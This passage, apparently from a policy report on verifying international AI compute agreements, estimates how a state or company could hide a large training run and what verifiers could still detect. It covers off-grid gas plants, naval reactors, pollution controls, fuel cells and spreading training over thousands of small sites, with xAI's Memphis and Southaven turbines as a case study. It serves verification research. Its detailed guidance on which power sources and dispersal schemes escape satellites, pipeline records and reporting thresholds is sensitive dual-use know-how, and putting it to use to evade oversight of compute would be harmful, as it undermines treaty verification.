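Ireland, by contrast, requires data centres to bring new generation onto the grid to offset their load, according to BloombergNEF. Developers will probably build gas plants to comply, but they must also match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy. Operators have to document both their demand and their supply under these rules, which gives a verifier more records. So not every policy that encourages companies to bring their own power makes islanding look normal, which is the effect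 Koopmanschap and Barten fear.

### Keeping an islanded training run going

An islanded data centre has to provide its own spare generators because it can't draw on the thousands of machines on the grid when its own equipment fails. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that gas plants are typically down for a third of the year or more. If that downtime were spread evenly over the year, a 380 MW load would need about 570 MW of generators.

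A training run could manage with fewer spare generators because it is short. The reference run lasts 2,400 hours, while Holbrook and colleagues cite a Caterpillar engine that needs its first major service after 20,000 hours. The operator could schedule maintenance before and after the run and keep spares only for breakdowns.

The number of spare generators a site needs depends on the size of each machine. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, uses more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. Ninety of these would cover the reference run. If each were available 95% of the time and they failed independently, 103 engines would keep at least 90 running 99.9% of the time, with only 14% extra. An operator using a single 400 MW turbine would need a second one as a backup. Assuming independent failures is optimistic, since a fault in the gas supply or the controls could stop every engine at once.

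Training also tolerates outages better than most commercial services do. Holbrook and colleagues have seen islanded projects plan for 99% or 99.9% uptime, which means 24 or 2.4 hours without power over 100 days. Customers would notice if a chatbot went down for a day. A training run can restart from its last saved state, although many short outages would waste more work than one long one. An operator hiding a run could therefore accept less reliable power than a company selling inference.

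Rapid changes in load are a harder problem. At Colossus 1, power demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Swings like these can twist a generator's shaft and wear it out, and xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to deal with them.

Batteries can't easily replace the engines and turbines altogether. Breakers trip when a short circuit causes a surge of current. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their normal current into a short circuit, but batteries, solar panels and fuel cells can deliver only about 1.2 to 2 times theirs. In an off-grid data centre that relies on those sources alone, the breakers may fail to trip. This makes it harder to avoid burning gas, which leaves fuel and exhaust traces that a verifier could look for.

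The equipment is also scarce. Holbrook and colleagues say the first available slots for the most sought-after turbines are past 2030. Udinmwen (2026), in *US AI data centers could match Mexico's total CO2 output by 2030*, reports that the backlog stretches to 2032. Smaller engines are easier to get, which is one reason data-centre developers have turned to them.

Building the plant also takes workers. At the peak of construction, large, efficient gas plants need about one worker for every two megawatts, or roughly 190 people for 380 MW. Engines and fuel cells need different trades, but building any large plant would increase the number of people who could report the project.

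### Could a naval reactor supply a hidden site?

A nuclear reactor would need no gas pipeline and produce no exhaust. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart write that at least 100 American naval reactors exist, each producing from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW, which one of the larger reactors could supply. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a state could probably, though not easily, set up hundreds of megawatts in secret for a training run spread over several sites.

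A 130 MW site has enough power for a large training run. It would complete the reference run in about 290 days with H100s, or perhaps less than 80 with the best chips of late 2026.

Naval reactors mostly drive propellers through steam turbines, so to power a data centre on land, a state would need to add large generators or build a new plant around the reactor design. A site with a single reactor would also have no backup, and the reactor would need batteries to cope with the same rapid swings in power demand as a gas plant.

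Generating power on site would also increase the heat the site gives off. If the plant turned 30% of its heat into electricity, supplying 130 MW would take a reactor producing about 430 MW of heat. All of it would have to leave the site, some from the reactor's steam system and the rest from the chips. That is more than three times the heat from a data centre of the same size on grid power. A coastal base could discharge the heat into the sea, where it would be harder to detect than heat from cooling towers. Teague and colleagues judged that thermal imaging would probably miss an underwater site, but they considered a load of only 150 to 200 MW.

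Very few operators could power a data centre with a naval reactor. Six states, all nuclear-armed, run nuclear-powered ships, and they keep the reactors outside international inspection. That secrecy would help hide the site, since rivals already expect guarded sites, specialist staff and missing information. But rivals also watch naval bases closely, and most existing reactors are inside ships that the navy wants to use. A reactor makes most sense for a state that fears its gas supply would reveal the site. A state less worried about that could put an ordinary gas plant on a military base, with far less engineering.

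## What do fuel, turbines and exhaust reveal about a self-powered site?

A gas plant on a military base would not show up in permit searches or utility bills, but it would still need turbines and fuel, and it would still emit exhaust. Gas deliveries are the most informative of these, because the fuel a plant burns is a good guide to how much power it makes. Exhaust is less useful. Satellites have clearly detected it from one AI power plant, but that plant was very large, and most of its turbines lacked standard pollution controls.

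### How much fuel would the reference run burn?

A plant's heat rate is the fuel energy it burns for each kilowatt-hour it generates, usually given in British thermal units (Btu). A reasonable figure for engines and small turbines is 9,500 Btu per kWh, which means that 36% of the fuel's energy becomes electricity. For the reference run at 380 MW:

- The site uses 9.12 million kWh a day, so the plant burns about 87 billion Btu.
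- Natural gas holds about 1,037 Btu per cubic foot, so that is 84 million cubic feet a day, more than 400,000 American homes use on average.
- Diesel holds about 137,000 Btu per gallon, so the plant would need 630,000 gallons a day. That is about 70 large tanker trucks, or one every 20 minutes, day and night.
- Burning the gas releases about 4,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) a day, or 460,000 tonnes over the run. Diesel would release about 6,400 tonnes a day.

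The most efficient large gas plants need only about 6,500 Btu per kWh, and older small turbines can need 11,000, so the gas figure could be anywhere from 57 to 97 million cubic feet. The load matters far more than the type of plant:

| Load | Gas per day | Diesel per day instead | Tanker trucks per day | CO2 per day from gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 MW (reference run, H100s) | 84 million cubic feet | 630,000 gallons | 70 | 4,600 tonnes |
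| 100 MW (same run, best chips of late 2026) | 22 million cubic feet | 166,000 gallons | 18 | 1,200 tonnes |
| 10 MW | 2.2 million cubic feet | 17,000 gallons | 2 | 120 tonnes |

Trucking diesel to the reference run would be conspicuous and very expensive, so a site of that size almost certainly needs a pipeline. A 10 MW site could instead run on two tankers of diesel a day, which would look normal at a busy truck stop.

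### Who sees the order for the turbines?

Turbine manufacturers learn of a private power plant before almost anyone else. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. Their backlogs are long, so a verifier with access to their order books would learn of a large plant years before it started running.

Smaller machines make this much harder. xAI had 69 turbines at Southaven, Mississippi, by August 2026, with a total capacity of 1,771 MW, according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026). They average 26 MW each, so 15 of them would cover the reference run, not counting spares. More companies make turbines of this size, many of the turbines come on trailers, and an operator can lease them or buy them second-hand.

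Leasing turbines can also leave records. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites securities filings in which the company leasing turbines to xAI says it expects to use them for 25 years. One of the company's contracts to power another data centre can run for up to 18 years. A lessor with no public investors would not have to publish this information.

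An order for 380 MW would also look ordinary in the United States, where it is about 0.2% of the gas capacity that Global Energy Monitor counted in development for data centres. It would stand out more in a country that rarely buys turbines. China and Russia build their own turbines, so foreign makers' records would reveal little about either country.

### What can an outsider learn from the pipeline?

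Interstate gas pipelines in the United States must publicly post how much gas they schedule for delivery at each point every day. The investigative outlet Data Desk used gas-flow data to follow xAI's Southaven plant, which powers the company's Colossus 2 data centre. Faisal (2026) reports in *Satellites Catch a 3.4-Mile Methane Cloud Over the Gas Line* that flows doubled from about 150 billion Btu a day in late May 2026 to more than 300 billion by late November.

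At 9,500 Btu per kWh, that is a rise from about 660 MW to 1,320 MW. If the turbines need 11,000 Btu per kWh, the later figure falls to about 1,140 MW. So an outsider who knows roughly which turbines a site uses can estimate its average power to within about 20%, and can see a rise or fall in load within a day. The reference run would need 87 billion Btu a day, more than a quarter of the late-November flow, which would be very hard to miss at a delivery point that previously took no gas.

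Pipeline contracts can give earlier warning because a plant has to reserve capacity before relying on it. Qiang and colleagues found that contracted capacity at xAI's delivery point rose on May 7, 2026, the month the turbine fleet reached 1.5 GW.

These records have large gaps even in the United States, where pipelines that stay within one state mostly don't have to post daily deliveries. *Unpacking the Pipeline* (Mitchell, Calderwood and Mueller, 2026) describes the American gas supply chain as historically a black box. Most other countries publish less, and a government hiding a run would publish nothing about that site.

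The pipeline is harder to conceal, at least during construction. Crews clear a strip of land to bury the pipe, and long lines need compressor stations to keep the gas moving. SynMax, which sells monitoring of energy projects, already tracks construction at compressor stations on several pipelines. For $25,000, its existing clients can add private monitoring of up to 50 sites a week. But a buried pipe reveals little about how much gas flows through it.

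Accidents can also reveal a supply line. On October 5, 2026, a compressor station on the line to xAI's plant vented about 12 million cubic feet of gas in 20 minutes, according to Faisal. The reference run would burn that much in about three and a half hours. The owner said it didn't have to notify regulators of the release, but at least three satellites detected the methane plume, which was up to 5.5 km long. But a verifier can't count on an accident, and this one showed only that a busy gas line existed.

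### Counting turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The best-documented outside investigation of a self-powered AI site concerns xAI's turbines in Memphis. Much of the record comes from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents the company's opponents in court. Its timeline, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, begins in June 2024, when xAI announced Colossus 1 in Memphis. Residents soon reported gas turbines on the site. In August, SELC asked the county health department for the permits, and the department had none.

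In January 2025, xAI applied to run 15 turbines. In April, SELC hired a plane and photographed 35. The mayor of Memphis replied that only 15 were running, so SELC went back with a thermal camera, which showed more than 30 giving off heat. SELC could count the turbines on site from ordinary photographs, but it needed thermal images to count those in use. In July, the county approved a permit for 15. By then xAI had removed the rest, after SELC threatened to sue.

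The pattern repeated at Southaven, the site of the power plant for Colossus 2. The first turbines arrived in August 2025, but according to SELC, the first public sign of them came in November, when neighbours complained about the noise. The plant is about 1.5 km from the data centre and across a state line, so an analyst who looked only at the data centre could have missed where its power came from.

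Mississippi's regulator classed these turbines as mobile because they were on trailers, so the state's exemption for temporary turbines covered them. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restated its position that such turbines need permits. Nearly two weeks later, reporters flew a thermal drone over the site. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the 27 unpermitted turbines were running, and that public records showed 18 had run since at least November.

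In March 2026, the state granted a permit for 41 permanent turbines with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), a catalyst in the exhaust that removes most nitrogen oxides. The permit did not cover the temporary units, which xAI kept adding because construction ran late. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) counted 59 turbines without federal clean-air permits in July. By late that month there were 69, of which 14 had SCR, according to Gauld and colleagues.

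Thermal images like these are excellent evidence, but a foreign verifier would struggle to get them, because SELC and Floodlight both took theirs by flying low over the site. Thermal sensors on most public satellites have a resolution of roughly 70 to 100 metres, which could show a hot power plant but is too coarse for counting its turbines. The plant would at least be a large heat source, since generating 380 MW from gas would give off about 680 MW of waste heat on top of the heat from the chips.

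### Where does the legal dispute stand?

The civil-rights organisation NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act in April 2026, and in May it asked the court to shut down the unpermitted turbines. The judge scheduled a hearing on that request for August 24, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The federal government then took xAI's side. The Justice Department argued that it had the power to end the suit, but the district court rejected this argument on October 19. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, adds that an appeals court had refused to pause the case. According to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026), the department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that the department can end the suit.

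On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Denies xAI Motion to Dismiss NAACP Clean Air Act Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's clean-air plan. That finding weakens xAI's main defence, but she did not decide whether the company broke the law. Residents have brought a separate suit over the noise.

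None of this was secret, yet xAI ran dozens of turbines for months before regulators or courts did much about it. In its filing, the government cited national security and the military's use of Grok, xAI's chatbot. A company that wanted to conceal a training run might get similar protection from a government that valued its work.

### How well can satellites measure the exhaust?

Burning gas in air produces nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide (NO2), which satellites can measure by the sunlight it absorbs. NASA's TEMPO instrument scans North America every hour in daylight. Similar South Korean and European instruments cover East Asia and Europe, and another European instrument, TROPOMI, covers the whole world about once a day.

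Gauld and colleagues used TEMPO to estimate the Southaven plant's emissions. They averaged scans over two-week periods, rotating each scan so that the wind blew in the same direction, and subtracted the pollution present before the turbines arrived. When they tested the method on seven power plants with monitors in their stacks, it underestimated emissions by a factor of 1.78, so they scaled their results up. The plume first appeared in December 2025. After February 2026 it averaged 870 ± 165 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour, about 19 times the 47 kg an hour implied by the March permit.

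Qiang and colleagues compared NO2 within 5 km of the turbines with levels 10 to 20 km away, on the same dates in different years. From April to July 2026, the gap widened by an amount equal to about half the earlier local average. TROPOMI showed the same change, which was the most unusual at any of 656 US urban locations since 2020.

They searched the contiguous United States for new, lasting peaks in NO2 without assuming where to look. Southaven ranked first in most versions of the search and second in the others, behind a wildfire in Colorado. This is their most important result for a verifier because it means satellites can find a big enough plant without a tip.

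Exhaust measurements are much less reliable for estimating a plant's size than for detecting it. Qiang and colleagues added up the expected emissions of each turbine and got 216 kg an hour for April to July, about a quarter of the estimate by Gauld and colleagues. A separate calculation from gas deliveries gave 181 to 309 kg an hour for mid-July to September. The periods don't match exactly, but that can't explain a fourfold difference. A turbine with selective catalytic reduction also emits about a tenth as much per unit of electricity as one without, so the same plume could come from a small plant without it or a much larger plant with it.

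Ground measurements would not have settled the matter. The two nearest recently active official NO2 monitors were 25 and 28 km away, and satellites showed no increase above either. Researchers working for TIME found that average NO2 around Colossus 1 had risen by only 3%, although peaks close to the site had risen by 79%. The City of Memphis's tests covered two days, and experts told MLK50 that the wind would have carried the pollution away from the sensors.

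### Would satellites see the reference run?

Published detection limits suggest that satellites probably would not detect a plant's nitrogen oxides if it had good pollution controls. *Pinpointing nitrogen oxide emissions from space* (Beirle et al., 2019) puts the limit for the satellite instrument TROPOMI at about 400 kg an hour, falling to about 110 kg in ideal conditions. Gauld and colleagues say their method could not detect 47 kg an hour at Southaven.

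The table applies four emission rates to the reference run. Holbrook and colleagues used the 0.10 rate as an illustrative figure for air permits.

| Type of plant | Nitrogen oxides per kWh | At 380 MW | At 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| With SCR (Qiang and colleagues) | 0.04 g | 15 kg an hour | 4 kg an hour |
| Illustrative permit rate | 0.10 g | 38 kg an hour | 10 kg an hour |
| Without SCR (Qiang and colleagues) | 0.46 g | 175 kg an hour | 46 kg an hour |
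| Without SCR (Gauld and colleagues) | 0.93 g | 353 kg an hour | 93 kg an hour |

The 380 MW plant would emit 0.4 to 8.5 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a day. With selective catalytic reduction (SCR), its emissions would be well below every published detection limit. Without SCR, they would fall between TROPOMI's limits for ideal and ordinary conditions, so a verifier might detect the plant in a desert but miss it near a city. A 100 MW plant's emissions would fall below TROPOMI's limit even without controls.

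A verifier who suspected a particular site could do somewhat better. Qiang and colleagues found that each additional 100 MW of turbines without SCR raised local NO2 by the same amount. At that rate, 380 MW would produce a bit more than half of the increase they saw from April to July. An increase of that size could well be detectable against several years of earlier data.

CO2 is harder to detect because the air already contains so much of it. *Quantifying CO2 emissions from individual power plants from space* (Nassar et al., 2017) measured emissions from large coal plants, which emitted tens of thousands of tonnes a day, while the reference run would emit 4,600 tonnes. CO2 may still be the better long-term signal, because instruments with finer resolution should lower the detection limit and an operator can't remove CO2 with a cheap catalyst.

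### Can grid power plants reveal a training run?

Emissions from other companies' power plants could also reveal a training run. If the run draws on the grid, some fossil-fuel plants have to burn more fuel to supply it, and large American plants that sell to the grid report their emissions by the hour. In *Hidden Environmental Footprints of AI Training*, Choi (2025) looked in those reports for signs of the training of Google's Gemini 1.0 model. Choi assumed that Google trained it in Council Bluffs, Iowa, from about May to September 2023, using an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

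Choi first had to work out which plants would respond. Electricity prices include a congestion charge that rises when power lines are full, so two places whose charges move together probably sit behind the same bottleneck. Choi ranked plants by how closely their charges had followed the data centre's before training began. Plants in the top tenth counted as close, and those in the bottom 60% were the comparison group. This gave about five close gas plants and 17 in the comparison group.

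The test, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in the close plants' emissions during the training months with the change in the others'. Relative to the others, each close plant emitted an extra 820 to 890 tonnes of CO2 a day and burned about 15 billion Btu more fuel. Emissions of nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide did not change significantly.

There are good reasons to doubt that training caused this. The two groups were already diverging before May 2023. Choi acknowledges this and thinks it may mean that training began earlier. In the months when Google was supposedly fine-tuning a later model, the estimated effect turned negative, to about -600 tonnes a day.

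The effect is also far too large for the training run to explain. Choi puts the extra emissions at about 480,000 tonnes of CO2 over four months. At the heat rate used above, that is about 950 GWh of electricity, more than the entire reference run needs. Choi's rough estimate for Gemini 1.0 is the annual electricity use of 6,000 to 10,000 households, or at most about 110 GWh. Even if the run took place there, something else on the grid must account for most of the change.

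This approach would also do little to find an undeclared run, because the analyst must already have a likely place and date. It doesn't help at all with an islanded site. Hourly emissions from the Southaven turbines were not publicly reported either.

### Do other power sources leave fewer traces?

An operator worried about exhaust could choose a different source of power. The table assumes the 380 MW reference run.

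| Source | Fuel deliveries | NO2 | CO2 per day | What satellite images could show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas engines or turbines | Pipeline | Up to 8.5 tonnes a day of nitrogen oxides | 4,600 tonnes | Exhaust stacks and strong heat |
| Gas fuel cells | Pipeline, with perhaps a quarter less gas | Almost none | About 3,400 tonnes | Long rows of identical cabinets |
| Nuclear reactor | Rare and under guard | None | None | Cooling towers or warm water |
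| Hydropower | None | None | None | A dam, with power lines to the site |
| Solar panels with batteries | None | None | None | About 40 square kilometres of panels |

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, so they remove the NO2 signal but still need the pipeline. They are therefore much more useful for evading a verifier who relies on satellites than one who can read the gas records.

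A nuclear reactor of this size would produce no exhaust but more than 1,100 MW of heat. Hydropower produces almost no waste heat at the dam, but dams are few and well known, and diverting 380 MW from an existing one would leave its usual customers short. Solar power is the easiest to see. Because panels produce nothing at night and well below their rated output for much of the day, the site would need about 1,500 MW of them, plus over 5,000 megawatt-hours of batteries. It could pass for an ordinary solar farm until someone noticed that no power line carried the electricity away.

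### Which traces survive when the records are secret?

If a state classifies its permits and pipeline data and closes the airspace, a foreign verifier loses the gas-flow estimate, the drone footage and almost everything that exposed xAI's turbines. Neighbours may still hear the noise, but they can't safely report it. The remaining evidence comes mostly from satellites, which can detect the strip cleared for the pipeline, the turbines and their stacks, the cooling equipment and the heat. Foreign turbine makers may also have records of the sale.

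Of these, ordinary images are the most useful. An analyst who recognises the turbines can add up their rated output to get an upper limit on the site's power. A roof would make the turbines harder to count, but they would still need large air intakes and exhaust stacks. NO2 is much less dependable, since SCR reduces it and is ordinary equipment that many clean-air rules already require. A state could also build beside an existing power station or refinery, where extra gas and exhaust would attract little attention.

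Cankaya argues in *Are you secretly training AI?* that an operator might mask any one physical sign, but that several together make detection feasible at large scale. This argument is plausible for 380 MW of turbines without pollution controls. It is much less convincing for the same run on the best chips of late 2026, which would need only about four turbines the size of xAI's, plus a spare. With selective catalytic reduction (SCR), their exhaust would be far too faint for current satellites to detect, and any country with a gas industry has many plants that size.

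## Can a run be hidden by spreading it over many small sites?

Cooling towers, gas pipelines and turbines are easier to miss at a small site, so an operator could try to divide one large run among many small sites. This used to be impractical because the chips in a training run had to exchange so much data, but researchers have since cut the amount drastically. Hiding a run this way now looks feasible at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. At 10^26 FLOP it would be extremely wasteful, and at any size it would not reduce the total electricity use.

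### Why training chips usually sit together

A large run normally keeps many copies of the model, each on its own group of chips. In every step, each group processes different data and works out how the model's numbers, or parameters, should change. These changes, called the gradient, take up about as much space as the model. All the groups have to average their gradients before the next step can begin, often less than a second later.

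Data centres have special networks for exchanging data during training. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second for links inside a server and tens for links between servers. Home internet connections are thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about 8 days. Training took about 235,000 steps, so with one exchange per step the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

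### Exchanging less data, less often

Low-communication training lets each site work alone for a while. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each round has four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same model.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data, for anything from a few steps to several hundred.
3. The sites report how far their parameters have moved, and a program averages these changes.
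4. The program updates the shared model using the average and some momentum from earlier rounds, and sends it back to the sites.

Sites that train for 500 steps between exchanges share data 1/500 as often as sites that exchange after every step. In the original experiments, this reduced the model's quality only slightly. Quality falls because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares this drift to two copies descending parallel valleys, where the average of their positions may be on the hill between them.

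The loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a centralised one.

Later methods reduce the traffic further. Sites can send each number with fewer digits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends the model in pieces while the chips keep computing. Combined with sending fewer digits, this cuts the required bandwidth about a hundredfold compared with ordinary training.

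The main advance of 2026 is that sites no longer have to wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a central program that merges updates as they arrive and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained this way matched the quality of ordinarily trained ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that a simulated run over eight data centres needed 0.84 gigabits per second (Gbps) of bandwidth instead of 198. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps.

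A run spread over many small sites can mix older and newer chips, so an operator could use old chips that nobody has registered. The run can also continue after losing a whole site, so shutting one down would not stop it.

Other researchers have removed the central program, so each site exchanges updates with only some of the others. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* tests this on models of up to about a billion parameters. *SPICE* (2026) finds that sending less data to more partners works better than sending more data to fewer, and that it limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows. That loss is the main obstacle to using thousands of sites, so reducing it further would make dispersal considerably cheaper.

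### How large are the runs trained this way?

Training runs on scattered computers are still tiny compared with those of the leading companies. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest training run with a known size. The table compares it with three runs that used scattered computers.

| Run | Parameters | FLOP | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 times as much |
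| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 times as much |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 times as much |

The gap to the newest models is probably wider. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2,700 times as much as Covenant-72B.

Of the three, Pluralis-8B is the most relevant to small sites. Avraham and colleagues trained it over 40 days on 330 machines, mostly consumer graphics cards on ordinary internet connections. Each machine held only part of the model, and machines joined or left more than 1,200 times. The run achieved 63% as much training per unit of computing power as a centralised run on H100s.

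Epoch AI found that the largest dispersed runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall. At those rates, dispersed runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubts that the growth can last, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips. That would be less of an obstacle for a state or a large company, which could buy the chips itself.

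Training Covenant-72B took about half of the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training, so a dispersed run at that threshold would require little that is untested. A dispersed run at 10^26 FLOP would be about 200 times the size of the largest published one.

### A few large campuses linked by fibre

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that link their own data centres and communities that pool computers over the internet. Large companies already link data centres for training. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

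Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a much larger example, a 10 GW run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The run would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times as much as was used to train Grok 4.

The design uses ordinary training, with an exchange after every step, so it avoids the losses of DiLoCo. Each step would take about 5 seconds, and the exchange would have to take less than a quarter of a second, so training would take at most 5% longer. Meeting that limit requires 4,800 km of dedicated fibre with 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

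A company might spread a run over several sites because it could get grid connections sooner and because utilities are often reluctant to commit several gigawatts to one customer. But even the smallest site in the design would draw 300 MW, which is far too much to go unnoticed.

The fibre could also reveal the network. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that linking smaller data centres would take large construction projects that a government could easily track. Their argument is convincing for Epoch's design, but less so for low-communication training. Douillard says existing internet connections between data centres could provide the 2 to 5 Gbps that Google used, so a verifier can't count on finding new construction.

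### Thousands of sites below a reporting threshold

Rahman studied much smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and Rahman simulated what an operator could train without any site exceeding that limit. The simulation assumes a 100 Mbps internet connection at each site and a well-funded operator with up to 740 days to finish. It also assumes the verifier is actively searching, using satellites, power records, internet traffic and inspections.

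The simulation multiplies the computation the chips perform by several efficiency factors:

- Training alone between exchanges costs about 2% to 10%.
- Compressing the updates costs about 1%.
- Averaging many copies that have drifted apart costs between 10% and 85%, and usually matters most.
- Splitting one copy of the model between sites adds a further loss, because the sites must also compress the intermediate results they pass to each other.

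A site with sixteen H100s also has too little memory to train a very large model, so the operator has to train a smaller one on far more data than would be ideal. At 10^26 FLOP, the simulated model gets about 50 times the most efficient amount of data for its size. Rahman therefore also calculates how much computation a well-designed run at a single site would need to produce an equally good model. The table calls this the effective compute.

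| Target (FLOP) | Hardware cost | Effective compute (FLOP) | Sites | Total power at full load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2 | 0.04 MW |
| 10^25 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 | 34 | 0.7 MW |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 | about 4,700 | 98 MW |

The last row is much less alarming than it looks, because after spending $3.8 billion on hardware, the operator could train a model with only about a fifth of 10^26 FLOP. That is about what Epoch estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about a twenty-fourth of what Grok 4 used. Better algorithms would make the new model more capable than GPT-4.

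Rahman finds that hiding a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much as training at one site. That figure depends heavily on internet speed. The hardware would cost $13 million at 1 Gbps, but $119 million at 30 Mbps and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbps.

At 10^26 FLOP, the dispersed run costs almost 40 times as much as a single-site run, rather than three times. This comparison uses the hardware cost per operation in Rahman's smallest case, at which a single site could perform 10^26 FLOP in the same two years with about $100 million of chips and servers. Dispersal is probably so expensive at this scale because the operator has to split each copy of the model between sites, which leaves the chips idle most of the time while data crosses slow connections.

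Most legal thresholds count all operations performed, even if the training is inefficient. Rahman's targets already allow for the losses from dispersal, so the chips would have to perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations to reach the 10^26 target. An operator would cross a threshold like California's with a smaller network than the table suggests, but the resulting model would be even weaker.

### How reliable is the simulation?

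The estimates for large networks are rough. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated them to up to 250 times more copies. More cautious assumptions about splitting a model between sites would cut the estimated effective compute of a 2,000-site run by 49%.

Three other assumptions favour the operator. The first is that the sites never have to wait for a late or broken machine. The second is that there is enough fresh training data, which at 10^26 FLOP means more text than anyone has yet collected from the open web. The third is that the operator is willing to train for two years. A run that long makes sense if a treaty has slowed AI progress, since otherwise a later run with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. At today's rate of progress, the same reasoning limits a run to about four and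 a half months.

Rahman argues that even a six-month run would far exceed the thresholds. But the hardware in the table would do only about a quarter as much computation in six months. The operator would need at least four times as many chips to reach the same target, and the extra sites would reduce efficiency further.

With newer methods, the simulation could underestimate how well training across many sites works. Rahman originally assumed that sites could compress their updates 16-fold, but Covenant-72B achieved 146-fold compression with negligible loss of quality. Methods like *SPICE* might also reduce the loss from using many copies, though nobody has shown this with thousands of sites.

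The simulation also covers only pretraining, the first and most communication-heavy stage. Developers then improve a model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Most of the computation goes into generating attempts, which separate machines can do with slightly outdated copies of the model. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, which used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. As developers devote more of their computation to reinforcement learning, they can spread more of it across sites with little loss of efficiency.

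### Does spreading a run out reduce its power use?

Spreading a run over many sites lowers the power drawn at each site but not the total. The 4,700 sites in Rahman's largest case hold about 75,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 98 MW at 1.3 kW each. A declared run of 10^26 FLOP would need 38 MW for 100 days. The hidden run could use up to 1,700 GWh over two years, compared with about 90 GWh for the declared one. Chips that spend much of their time waiting would draw somewhat less.

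None of this would help a verifier who looks at sites one at a time. Each site draws about 20 kW, as much as 16 average American homes and a fifth of the smallest site that Koopmanschap and Barten considered. To a utility, it would look like an ordinary small business. The total of 98 MW wouldn't stand out either, since it is about 0.02% of American electricity demand.

### What about sites of 1 to 10 MW?

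An operator would need to keep sites as small as 20 kW only if a rule required small groups of chips to be registered, and no current law requires this. If the verifier relied only on power use and satellite images, the operator could use sites of 1 to 10 MW, which hold far more memory and lose less efficiency.

If every eightfold increase in the number of sites requires 1.5 times as much computation, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, the operator has to add sites to do the extra computation, which raises the amount required again. The table gives rough estimates of the number of sites at which the reference run would still finish in 100 days. The last column gives the inspections per find, calculated with the earlier formula, the weak screen and the same assumed numbers of look-alike sites.

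| Chips | Size of each site | Sites needed | Total power | Inspections per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10 MW | 92 | 920 MW | 6 |
| H100 | 1 MW | 1,600 | 1,600 MW | 7 |
| Best of late 2026 | 10 MW | 18 | 180 MW | 29 |
| Best of late 2026 | 1 MW | 305 | 305 MW | 34 |

A single hidden site would take 501 inspections to find at 10 MW and 10,001 at 1 MW. Spreading the run out makes part of it much easier to find, because there are more hidden sites among the innocent ones. The efficiency loss probably shrinks for larger models, so the operator might need fewer sites than this. But even with no loss, the verifier would need only 14 to 101 inspections for each hidden site it found.

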